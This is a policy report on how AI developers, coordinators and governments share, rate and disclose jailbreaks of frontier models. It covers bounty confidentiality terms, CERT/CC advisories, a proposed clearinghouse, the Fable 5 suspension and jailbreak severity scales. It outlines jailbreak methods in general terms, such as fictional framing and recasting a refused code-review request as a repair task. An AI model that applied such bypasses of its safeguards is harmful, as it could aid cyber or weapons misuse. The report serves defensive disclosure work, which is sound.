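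The evidence is too weak to conclude that these companies cooperate when they are losing money and do little when only the public is at risk. The agreement that covers jailbreaks came a year before the report about copying, and members say they have used it. Companies also have a better reason to keep quiet about jailbreaks than about copying, because publicizing a jailbreak can teach people how to make a model produce malware. We may know more about the exchange on copying partly because the companies want governments to act against copying. OpenAI, for instance, sent Congress a memo accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of it.

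The two problems also overlap. Meserole told Congress that distillation can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that if the copy's developer then releases it openly, criminals can use it without getting past the original company's defences. An attacker with such a copy may not need a jailbreak. This safety argument may also matter for the FMF's rules, which allow members to use information for threat detection only if the purpose is safety or security, and do not include protecting profits among the permitted uses.

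Companies share only limited information even about copying, where they have a common commercial interest. The newspaper's sources blamed uncertainty about what antitrust law allows companies to share, and the same uncertainty could affect what they share about jailbreaks.

### Developers outside the Forum

SpaceXAI, which many reports still call xAI, is the most obvious absence from the FMF. FAR.AI's tests found more universal jailbreaks in its Grok 4.5 than in any of the other three models tested, so it could benefit a great deal from other companies' reports and fixes. Nvidia, Mistral, Cohere, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other Chinese developers aren't members either.

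In February 2026, the FMF said it intended to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It was still working on this in May, and in June Meserole named only the six members as parties to the agreement. The FMF hasn't announced which companies it has approached or whether they would have to meet the same conditions as members. If non-members must first show a strong commitment to safety, the exchange may leave out developers with weak safeguards, even though their users can misuse the same techniques. To limit the damage from a leak, the FMF could give non-members descriptions and fixes first, and full prompts later.

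**Government testers.** Some developers outside the FMF have another route, through governments. Meserole told Congress that many frontier developers already have voluntary channels with the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He cited a May 2026 report on deals between the government and technology companies, including xAI.

CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that Anthropic gave researchers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute access to its models and classifiers. The researchers found a universal jailbreak so serious that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the flaw. OpenAI gave the UK institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without guardrails and access to its internal monitoring models. The institute used these to look for ways around the protections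 against biological misuse.

Testers who have broken one company's defences can use what they learned on the next company's, so their work may spread knowledge of jailbreaks even if the companies send each other nothing. They are also well placed to notice that two companies share a weakness. But the companies described their own exchanges with each government, and did not indicate that the testers pass one company's jailbreaks to another. A company might give testers less access if it thought they would share its jailbreaks with other companies.

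**The White House accord.** SpaceXAI also signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026, together with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. This brings SpaceXAI and Nvidia, which aren't FMF members, into contact with four companies that are. The commitments reported from the two-page accord concern each company's internal controls and audits and don't include telling each other about jailbreaks, though engineers who meet regularly may find it easier to contact each other informally.

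OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. If these standards required companies to report serious jailbreaks, some sharing that is now voluntary could become mandatory. But the reports wouldn't necessarily reach other developers, and the companies haven't explained how they would enforce the standards or who else could join.

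None of these arrangements is known to include a Chinese developer. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a new centre for sharing information among AI companies, partly to help them stop distillation. American developers have accused Chinese companies of distillation, so the two groups would be unlikely to exchange jailbreaks through the centre.

Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so a private warning would mainly help the developer protect its own chatbot and its next release. For now, Chinese developers are most likely to learn of a jailbreak of an American company's model when somebody publishes it or when the person who found it contacts them directly.

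## How does a jailbreak found by an outside researcher reach every affected developer?

An outside researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models usually has to tell each company separately. Some companies have no suitable way to receive reports, and others accept a report only if the researcher promises to keep it secret. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

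### One researcher's attempt

The jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI in October 2025 also worked on other companies' models. He had found it by accident that September, when he realised he could turn a prompt for generating test data into an attack. Within about three days, he confirmed that it worked unchanged on three of four leading models. He eventually tried it on 23 models from seven developers, and it fully jailbroke at least one from each.

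He started contacting developers that month, through official channels where he could find them and informally otherwise. He gave the full prompt to the affected developers he reached. Almost a year later, some had fixed the problem and others were still releasing new models with the same weakness. Grok had become much harder to jailbreak with his prompt, but SpaceXAI hasn't confirmed that it acted on his email, so he can't tell whether his report made a difference.

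Even researchers with good contacts at developers have no guarantee that their findings will be acted on, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release, and he knows people at others. The two write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

### What five companies accept

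The table follows Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account of the companies' policies in August 2026.

| Company | Route for a jailbreak | Who can use it | Non-disclosure agreement | May the finder tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bug bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, for cyber misuse of Fable 5 | Programme on HackerOne | Anyone | No | Yes |
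| OpenAI, for the same types of weapon | Bug bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes | Not clearly |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | Any user | None mentioned | No restriction mentioned |
| Meta | None mentioned | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | Anyone | None mentioned | No restriction mentioned |

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Those programmes cover more traditional problems, such as ways of stealing company data or getting into other users' accounts.

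Other sources support parts of this account. Anthropic has announced the HackerOne programme. Longpre and colleagues found that Google's programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it distinguishes, and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. They also list a public form for reporting harmful content to OpenAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't discuss that form, but it seems closer to Google's feedback buttons than to a channel for technical reports.

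Longpre and colleagues' survey lists the reporting forms at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as allowing public disclosure and some coordination with other organisations. This seems to conflict with the table, but the Anthropic form in the survey is for the company's general security-flaw programme, not its restricted bounty for weapons jailbreaks. The terms on which a company accepts a report can therefore depend on which of its forms the researcher finds.

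Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 grades for risk assessment, which partly reflect how companies handle outside reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Google got the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that pay for jailbreaks, so the grades must depend largely on other factors.

### What the confidentiality terms prevent

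Anthropic's bounty program for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a participant could still report the same jailbreak to another affected company. Anthropic's wording, at least, seems to forbid this without consent.

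The two agreements could also conflict. If a jailbreak works on both Claude and ChatGPT, a researcher who submits it to Anthropic's bounty may break that agreement by then submitting it to OpenAI's, and vice versa. The researcher could first warn companies that require no agreement, but those companies have the weakest reporting channels.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that developers need some secrecy. They object that the agreements continue after the company has fixed the flaw, and they want exceptions that would let researchers notify governments and other affected developers. These exceptions would add only a small risk of leaks if the recipients were careful, but the first company would lose control over when its competitors learn about its failures.

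Strict terms may also drive some researchers away. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they might not be paid. When OpenAI opened a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News were mostly critical, and one who was interested in the work thought the agreement was a lot to ask. Forum comments can't show how many capable testers stayed away, but Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

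Anthropic's cyber programme avoids most of these problems. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. But the programme pays nothing and covers only Fable 5.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened this programme because of government pressure after the Fable 5 dispute, not because cyber jailbreaks are more dangerous than weapons jailbreaks. The timing is consistent with their suspicion. Another possible reason is that researchers can often demonstrate a cyber jailbreak on a harmless test program, whereas proving that a weapons jailbreak works may mean producing dangerous instructions. That would justify stricter handling of the model's answers in weapons cases, but not a permanent ban on telling other developers that the jailbreak exists.

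### Google's case against a jailbreak bounty

Google has argued that a disclosure programme isn't the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. A separate form lets users explain why an answer is illegal in their country, but Google warns that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Neither tool has a place to describe how the jailbreak works.

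Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results with retrained classifiers support this, at least for attackers who reuse a known technique. Google's argument is stronger for attackers who keep adapting, since they beat most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. But a slow fix is a weak reason to turn down detailed reports, because Google could use a report straight away to search its logs for the same attack, even if it needed a year to correct the underlying weakness.

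Cost may be a better argument against paying for every jailbreak. FAR.AI's random search found a universal jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro for about $278, so a bounty of several thousand dollars could attract hundreds of similar submissions. Google could avoid this by accepting jailbreaks without paying for them, as Anthropic does for Fable 5, or by paying only for the first example of each technique.

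### Coordinated disclosure through CERT/CC

The software industry has long used coordinated disclosure to handle flaws that affect several companies. The finder tells the affected companies first and publishes after an agreed embargo. When there are many companies, a neutral coordinator can notify them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this since 1988. It takes a report, contacts the companies, helps them arrange fixes and publishes an advisory. Under the older norms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to restore, an embargo lasted a few months, and the finder could still talk privately to other affected parties during it.

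CERT/CC has already tried this with jailbreaks. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two techniques reported by David Kuszmar and Jacob Liddle. Kuszmar's used a fictional scenario and worked on eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. Liddle's approached forbidden subjects indirectly and worked on all of these except Meta AI. Each technique worked with nearly the same wording on every service it affected. CERT/CC judged each technique low severity on its own but thought the number of affected services increased the risk.

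CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, which it listed as the company behind Grok, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, giving the first five companies 50 days' notice, Meta 38 and X 17. CERT/CC named Microsoft's Copilot as affected but published no entry for Microsoft, so the public record doesn't show whether Microsoft received a warning.

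Only DeepSeek has a statement on file. Three weeks after the notice, it answered that its model had made up the "internal parameters" it seemed to have revealed. DeepSeek considered the report a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and apparently didn't think that counted as a vulnerability. It promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC then recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by Kuszmar's jailbreak, although the same advisory lists DeepSeek among the services where the jailbreak worked.

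CERT/CC listed the status of the other six companies as "unknown" and noted that it had received no statement from them. But it also wrote that various affected companies had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. Some may have replied privately, but the advisory doesn't show which companies made which changes.

Kuszmar got a clearer response to an earlier report. In January 2025, CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) described a jailbreak he had found only in ChatGPT. Cullen, who wrote both advisories, included a statement from OpenAI thanking Kuszmar and saying it was constantly working to make its models more robust. Two cases are too few to show that companies respond less often when they share a flaw, but a company probably finds it easier to stay silent when seven other services have the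 same problem.

CERT/CC reached DeepSeek, Mistral and the company behind Grok, which are all outside the Frontier Model Forum. It also made the matter public even though most companies had filed no statement. A coordinator like CERT/CC can't force a company to fix anything, but companies can't use a confidentiality agreement to keep the matter quiet forever.

### One report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers had never heard of CERT/CC or didn't know which companies accepted reports. Those who did know faced a different form at every organisation. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while MITRE's has 53. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations could take a researcher a day or more.

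FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released on 1 July 2026, is meant to reduce the work of reporting a flaw. The researcher first answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the researcher fills in between six and about 30 fields, depending on the case.

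FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a standard file that other organisations' software can read. It suggests recipients based on the models named in the report, and the researcher decides who gets a copy. The tool doesn't keep its own collection of reports, so it is a less attractive target for thieves than a central database.

At its release, FLARE-AI could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it gave researchers a file and a list of recipients, and the researchers had to send the file themselves. Its design advisers included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Cohere and Nvidia, but not from SpaceXAI.

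FLARE-AI can send reports to destinations including VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that specialists review each report VINCE receives and contact the affected developers if they think it is warranted. They can also contact companies that have built products on those developers' models. These products probably share the weakness, but the researcher may not know about the companies.

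FLARE-AI makes it easier to send a report but doesn't check whether the jailbreak works. A developer that ignores emails could also ignore reports from FLARE-AI. Some of the possible recipients are incident databases that publish what they receive, so a researcher who sends the same file to everybody should leave out the working prompt.

Mozilla runs a bug bounty for generative AI called 0din. According to Longpre and colleagues, it accepts reports about any company's system, coordinates with other organisations and allows public disclosure, but doesn't accept anonymous reports. A programme like this could avoid one conflict of interest in developers' own bounties, where the company whose model failed also decides whether the jailbreak deserves a reward.

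### Governments as go-betweens

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both see attacks on several companies' models, so either institute could pass on a technique without revealing its source. Its testers could try an attack from company A's model on company B's during their next evaluation and report the result to B as their own finding. This works only if B lets them test its models and A's agreement with the institute allows them to reuse the attack. It also depends on what outsiders tell the institute, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe current bounty agreements prevent participants from telling governments about a jailbreak. An institute may therefore never learn of some of the most serious ones.

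The US government has also considered a dedicated exchange for companies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it asked the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Companies in other industries already exchange warnings about threats through such centres. The AI centre would share information about threats to AI security, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

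In February 2026, a US centre for sharing information about AI threats was still under discussion. In Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), Nick Andersen of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he didn't know when it would finish. IT-ISAC, the existing centre for the information technology industry, had proposed a quicker option, judging by the title of its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Using an existing centre would avoid building a new organisation, but its staff would need to learn how to test and handle jailbreaks.

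The government moved faster on software vulnerabilities than on jailbreaks. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives a deadline of 2 July for forming it. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes the result, Gold Eagle, as a voluntary system for managing software vulnerabilities that AI models discover. If an AI finds a hole in a hospital's software, Gold Eagle can help get it fixed, but the published descriptions of Gold Eagle don't mention jailbreaks, such as a prompt that makes the AI help someone attack the hospital.

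Gold Eagle could still slow the response to jailbreaks. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and opens cases in VINCE, which also receives reports from FLARE-AI. Jailbreaks may therefore have to compete for attention with a growing number of ordinary software flaws.

### The proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take over most of the work that now falls on the researcher. Their clearinghouse would have four functions:

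1. It would accept reports from users and researchers all year round, after checking who they are.
2. It would grade each jailbreak on a scale developed with all the leading companies, with outside specialists checking whether the model's answers are really dangerous.
3. It would notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, set an embargo that leaves reasonable time for a fix, and help the companies share defences.
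4. After the embargo, it would pay the finder, help them publish with credit, and release statistics on how often each model fails and how long the fixes take.

Myers's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes similar, earlier plans for a "Disclosure Coordination Center" and a prototype website for standard flaw reports. The team behind the proposal was discussing a pilot of the centre with partners. Longpre, who worked on the proposal, later led development of FLARE-AI, which does much of what the website was meant to do.

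CERT/CC already performs much of the first and third functions, so expanding its work on AI might be quicker than founding a new body. But CERT/CC would need people who can tell whether a chatbot's chemistry advice is dangerous, and probably an agreement with developers about testing their models. A new body could specialise in this, though it would have to earn the kind of trust that CERT/CC has built over decades.

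### Who would pay for it?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the participating developers fund the bounties. Sharing the cost could make this cheap. If a jailbreak that worked on five companies' products earned a $20,000 reward, each company would pay $4,000. But charging by the number of flaws would cost the companies with the weakest safeguards the most, and they could refuse to join. A flat fee would avoid this, but it would make well-defended companies pay for reports that mostly concern their competitors.

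Companies that pay for the clearinghouse might also pressure it to grade their failures leniently. Published criteria and appeals to an outside expert would help, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend both for companies that still grade jailbreaks themselves.

With public funding, the clearinghouse would depend less on developers but more on politics. CISA, for example, sponsors CERT/CC's advisories. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the White House left CISA out of its new AI task force, and that experts feared this would make it harder for the task force to work with operators of critical infrastructure. A clearinghouse that relied on a single agency could suffer if that agency lost influence, though CISA's exclusion doesn't mean that CERT/CC will lose its funding.

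### Who would check the reporters and their reports?

Identity checks would help a clearinghouse avoid paying criminals or giving them confidential details about other companies' fixes. They do little to stop a criminal from obtaining the reported jailbreak, since whoever submits it already has it. They might also discourage honest researchers who broke a company's usage policy to find the flaw. Only 3 of the 12 systems in Longpre and colleagues' survey, including CERT/CC's, accept anonymous reports. A clearinghouse could also accept them and require identification only from people who want payment or access to confidential discussions.

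Checking the reports themselves would probably take far more work, and software security shows how that work can grow. The CVE Program, which assigns a reference number to each publicly known software flaw, held a forum on AI-discovered vulnerabilities in July 2026. CVE Program (2026) records that the growing number of reports was increasing the work at every stage, from sorting and checking them to fixing the flaws. Microsoft's Elizabeth Eigner told a conference in August that vulnerabilities were arriving "at an AI pace" while people were still processing them "at a human scale", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

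Jailbreaks could be even harder to process. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks of Grok by combining known techniques, so one person with similar software could overwhelm a clearinghouse with reports in an afternoon. Staff would also need to try each prompt several times on every company's models, because a model that refuses once may comply on another attempt. They could save a lot of work by grouping reports that use the same technique and testing a few from each group. Grouping would still require judgement, since two jailbreaks can use the same technique without sharing a sentence, whereas duplicate reports of a software bug often point to the same code.

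### Can developers fix a jailbreak before the embargo ends?

A developer can often block a known technique before a typical embargo ends. Sangfor's system updates its classifier in about 16 hours, and most of the companies in the CERT/CC case had 50 days. The developer would also need time to test for false alarms and release the update, but probably not months.

Correcting the weakness in the model itself can take much longer. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability and have no near-term fix. For example, if a model follows instructions written in an unusual code because it is good at understanding codes, its developer may not be able to remove the weakness without making the model less useful. An embargo would then give the developer time to add a classifier, but the jailbreak might work again if someone found a way around the classifier.

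When a jailbreak works on several developers' models, each developer has to make and test its own fix, and the slowest could leave its users exposed long after the others have finished. If the clearinghouse waited for every fix before publishing, one company could delay publication indefinitely. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak still worked on some developers' new models almost a year after he began reporting it, so even a long embargo might not have given every developer enough time to fix it.

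A fixed deadline would put more pressure on slow companies, as long as the clearinghouse published only a general description and kept the working prompt private. For open-weight models, even a long embargo wouldn't protect the copies already in use.

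## How do developers and governments decide how serious a jailbreak is?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, AI developers had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak, and governments had no agreed standard for when to step in. Three days later, a dispute between the US government and Anthropic over one jailbreak took the model offline for 19 days. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have since each drafted a rating scale. Both scales depend heavily on whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything they couldn't get from other tools, which was also the main point of dispute over Fable 5. Neither scale raises a jailbreak's rating for working on other companies' models.

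### What Amazon found

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

Amazon was an investor in Anthropic as well as a competitor. GeekWire reports that it had invested $13 billion since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. It also sells access to Claude through its cloud business.

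Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty expert who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon researchers' paper and described it in a company post, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 and two other Anthropic models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when asked to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

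A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could therefore use the same approach to look for flaws in somebody else's software.

### Did Amazon tell Anthropic first?

Amazon probably told Anthropic before it told the government, but there is little public evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then brought up the finding on 11 June, during a call with White House officials scheduled for another topic. Fortune's account of the call comes from two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon, who may want to make the company look good.

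Other evidence confirms only that Anthropic had the paper before the government acted. Moussouris writes that Anthropic gave it to her privately, when nobody expected export controls. Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that it had reviewed a report it believed was behind the government's order. But Anthropic could have received the paper after Jassy's call and still had time to review it and give it to Moussouris before the government acted. On 15 June, Kahn wrote that it was still unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic.

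If Amazon began testing Fable 5 on launch day, Anthropic had at most two days' notice before the call. In the case that the CERT Coordination Center handled in 2025, the companies had 17 to 50 days before publication.

Reports also conflict on why Amazon spoke to the government. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said Amazon called officials that evening to share its report, which sounds more deliberate than Fortune's version. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Politico report, also based on an unnamed source, that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions.

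### From the phone call to the order

According to PixelMind AI's summary of the Axios report, at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials with concerns that night or the next morning.

Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that the administration then tried for nearly 24 hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly had 90 minutes to remove the model and had received no warning of a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true if the talks ended with an ultimatum. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly argued that the bypass was narrow.

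Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic said the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

There may have been another reason for the hurry. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same method, but its reporters could not establish what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic replied that it blocks access from inside China and that the White House had never raised the matter with it. Evidence of real attacks would have been a good reason to act quickly, but no one has published any.

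The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

### Was the finding serious?

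Moussouris denies that the paper showed any bypass of the model's safeguards. She argues that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that security staff need a model that can find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. She thinks Anthropic could not meaningfully prevent this behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledges that the colleagues who signed with her had not read the paper.

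Anthropic accepted that the researchers had got past a safeguard, but said they had reached only the probably harmless requests that it blocks as a safety margin. Weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 demonstrated one exploit, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

The administration's view is known mainly from unnamed sources, who told Axios that Amazon had reached parts of the Mythos model that pose a national security threat.

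The finding looks like a jailbreak by the definition in *SoK*, because Fable 5 refused a request in one form and then largely fulfilled it in another. A jailbreak isn't necessarily dangerous, and Anthropic's comparison with other models, the best public evidence on the danger, suggests that an attacker gained very little. But Anthropic chose the comparison while it was trying to get the model back on sale. The one exploit demonstration also weakens its case. Anthropic's own list of what Fable 5 should block includes developing exploits, so the demonstration seems to have gone beyond the safety margin, even if other models could have written the exploit.

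Anthropic's new classifier does stop the technique, but Moussouris was right that a fix would get in the way of ordinary coding.

The breadth of the jailbreak does not easily explain the US government's response to Fable 5. The UK AI Security Institute had found its universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order against Anthropic two months later as the first known US use of export controls of this kind, so the broader jailbreak of GPT-5.5 had not led to such an order. However, the cases differ in that a government institute found the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, and Anthropic had repeatedly said its Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards.

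### Two scales for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. By early November, the FMF had released version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. The FMF advises against relying on its framework until the comment period ends, according to Tom's Hardware. Graders score a jailbreak on four points under both scales.

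| What graders assess | Anthropic's draft | The FMF's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How much the attacker gains over existing tools | 0 for no gain, 4 for expert-level output or a big boost to experts, with severe consequences if misused | 0 for no gain, 3 if the model can attack about as well as it could without safeguards |
| How many kinds of attack it works for | 0 for a single vulnerability, more for a wider range of tasks | 0 for a single action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
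| How easily someone who knows it can use it | More if the model does most of the work and the user needs little skill with AI | 0 if an expert has to steer the model, 3 if a novice can run a largely automated attack |
| How easily an attacker can obtain it | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, full marks if it is public | 0 if it requires huge computing costs, privileged access or special infrastructure, 3 if anyone can look it up |

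On Anthropic's scale, graders add the four scores and convert the total into one of five levels:

- CJS-0: informational
- CJS-1: low
- CJS-2: medium
- CJS-3: high
- CJS-4: critical

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer, grading stops and it is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

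Graders can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix, or if it becomes much worse when combined with another known flaw. A single answer from the model can also justify a higher level, for example if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak revealed a critical vulnerability in software that millions of people use. Anthropic would not want low scores for breadth and ease of use to keep the level down in that case.

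The FMF divides its four scores into severity and likelihood, then combines them into a rating from low to critical. The attacker's gain again matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak would score zero for gain unless the model did the job better. The FMF stresses that a jailbreak with a zero can still be harmful, and says a company should handle it through its ordinary policies and security ratings.

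Both scales cover only cyber misuse, so neither would rate a jailbreak for giving guidance on chemical weapons, as the one Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI did. Such guidance, if leaked, could be far more dangerous than a list of software bugs.

### Why a rating can fall while the jailbreak stays the same

Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used logging program. In one scenario, a jailbreak makes a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, the month the vulnerability became public. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then, so the attacker would have gained a lot and the rating would be well above zero. If a jailbreak made a model do the same thing today, the attacker would gain nothing, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

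Comparing the help a jailbreak provides with what public tools already offer is sensible if the aim is to rank dangers, because blocking one source of help achieves little when the same help is widely available. But a rating then needs a date, and a company has to repeat the comparison as public tools improve. A company that doesn't want to report a jailbreak also has a reason to wait, because better public tools could lower the jailbreak's rating.

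The Amazon finding would probably be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison is right. If Axios's sources are right that it unlocked dangerous parts of Mythos, its score for the attacker's gain could be near the top. A scale would at least have focused the argument on whether other available models could do the same work, which both sides could test. They would still have had to agree on which models to compare, how many attempts to allow and who should run the tests.

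Officials may not use these scales. The White House has discussed its own framework for evaluating the cyber risks of advanced models with OpenAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *View*. That framework is for assessing models before release, not individual jailbreaks. But if officials also judge jailbreaks by unpublished criteria, a company that rates a jailbreak as low severity can't predict whether the government will agree.

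### A formula that counts companies

0din, Mozilla's bug bounty for generative AI, does give weight to transfer. 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10:

$$\text{score} = 10 \times (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3S + 0.3F)$$

Here $V$ is the share of tested companies (vendors) whose models the jailbreak works on, $M$ is the share of tested models, and $S$ is the share of tested subjects. $F$ is the average quality of the answers, from 0 to 1.

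In 0din's example, a jailbreak works on models from 3 of 5 companies, on 7 of 10 models and for 2 of 3 subjects, and its answers average 80 percent for quality. The score is

$$10 \times (0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.15 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.667 + 0.3 \times 0.8) = 6.95$$

The companies and models affected contribute 2.55 of those points. The same jailbreak would score 5.05 if it worked on only one model from one company, and 8.4 if it worked on all ten models from all five companies.

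0din gives more weight to the number of companies affected than to the number of models, so a jailbreak that works on one model from each of three developers scores higher than one that works on three models from the same developer. It also requires a jailbreak to work on at least one model from a developer other than SpaceXAI, Mistral and Cohere, because it considers the Grok, Mistral and Command R models too prone to breaking their own rules. This requirement guards against the baseline problem in transfer studies, where an attack seems to transfer only because the target models are weak.

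The score still depends on which models the tester includes. If the tester in the example had tried 31 models, the most that 0din counts, and the jailbreak had still worked on only 7, it would have scored about 6.2 instead of 6.95.

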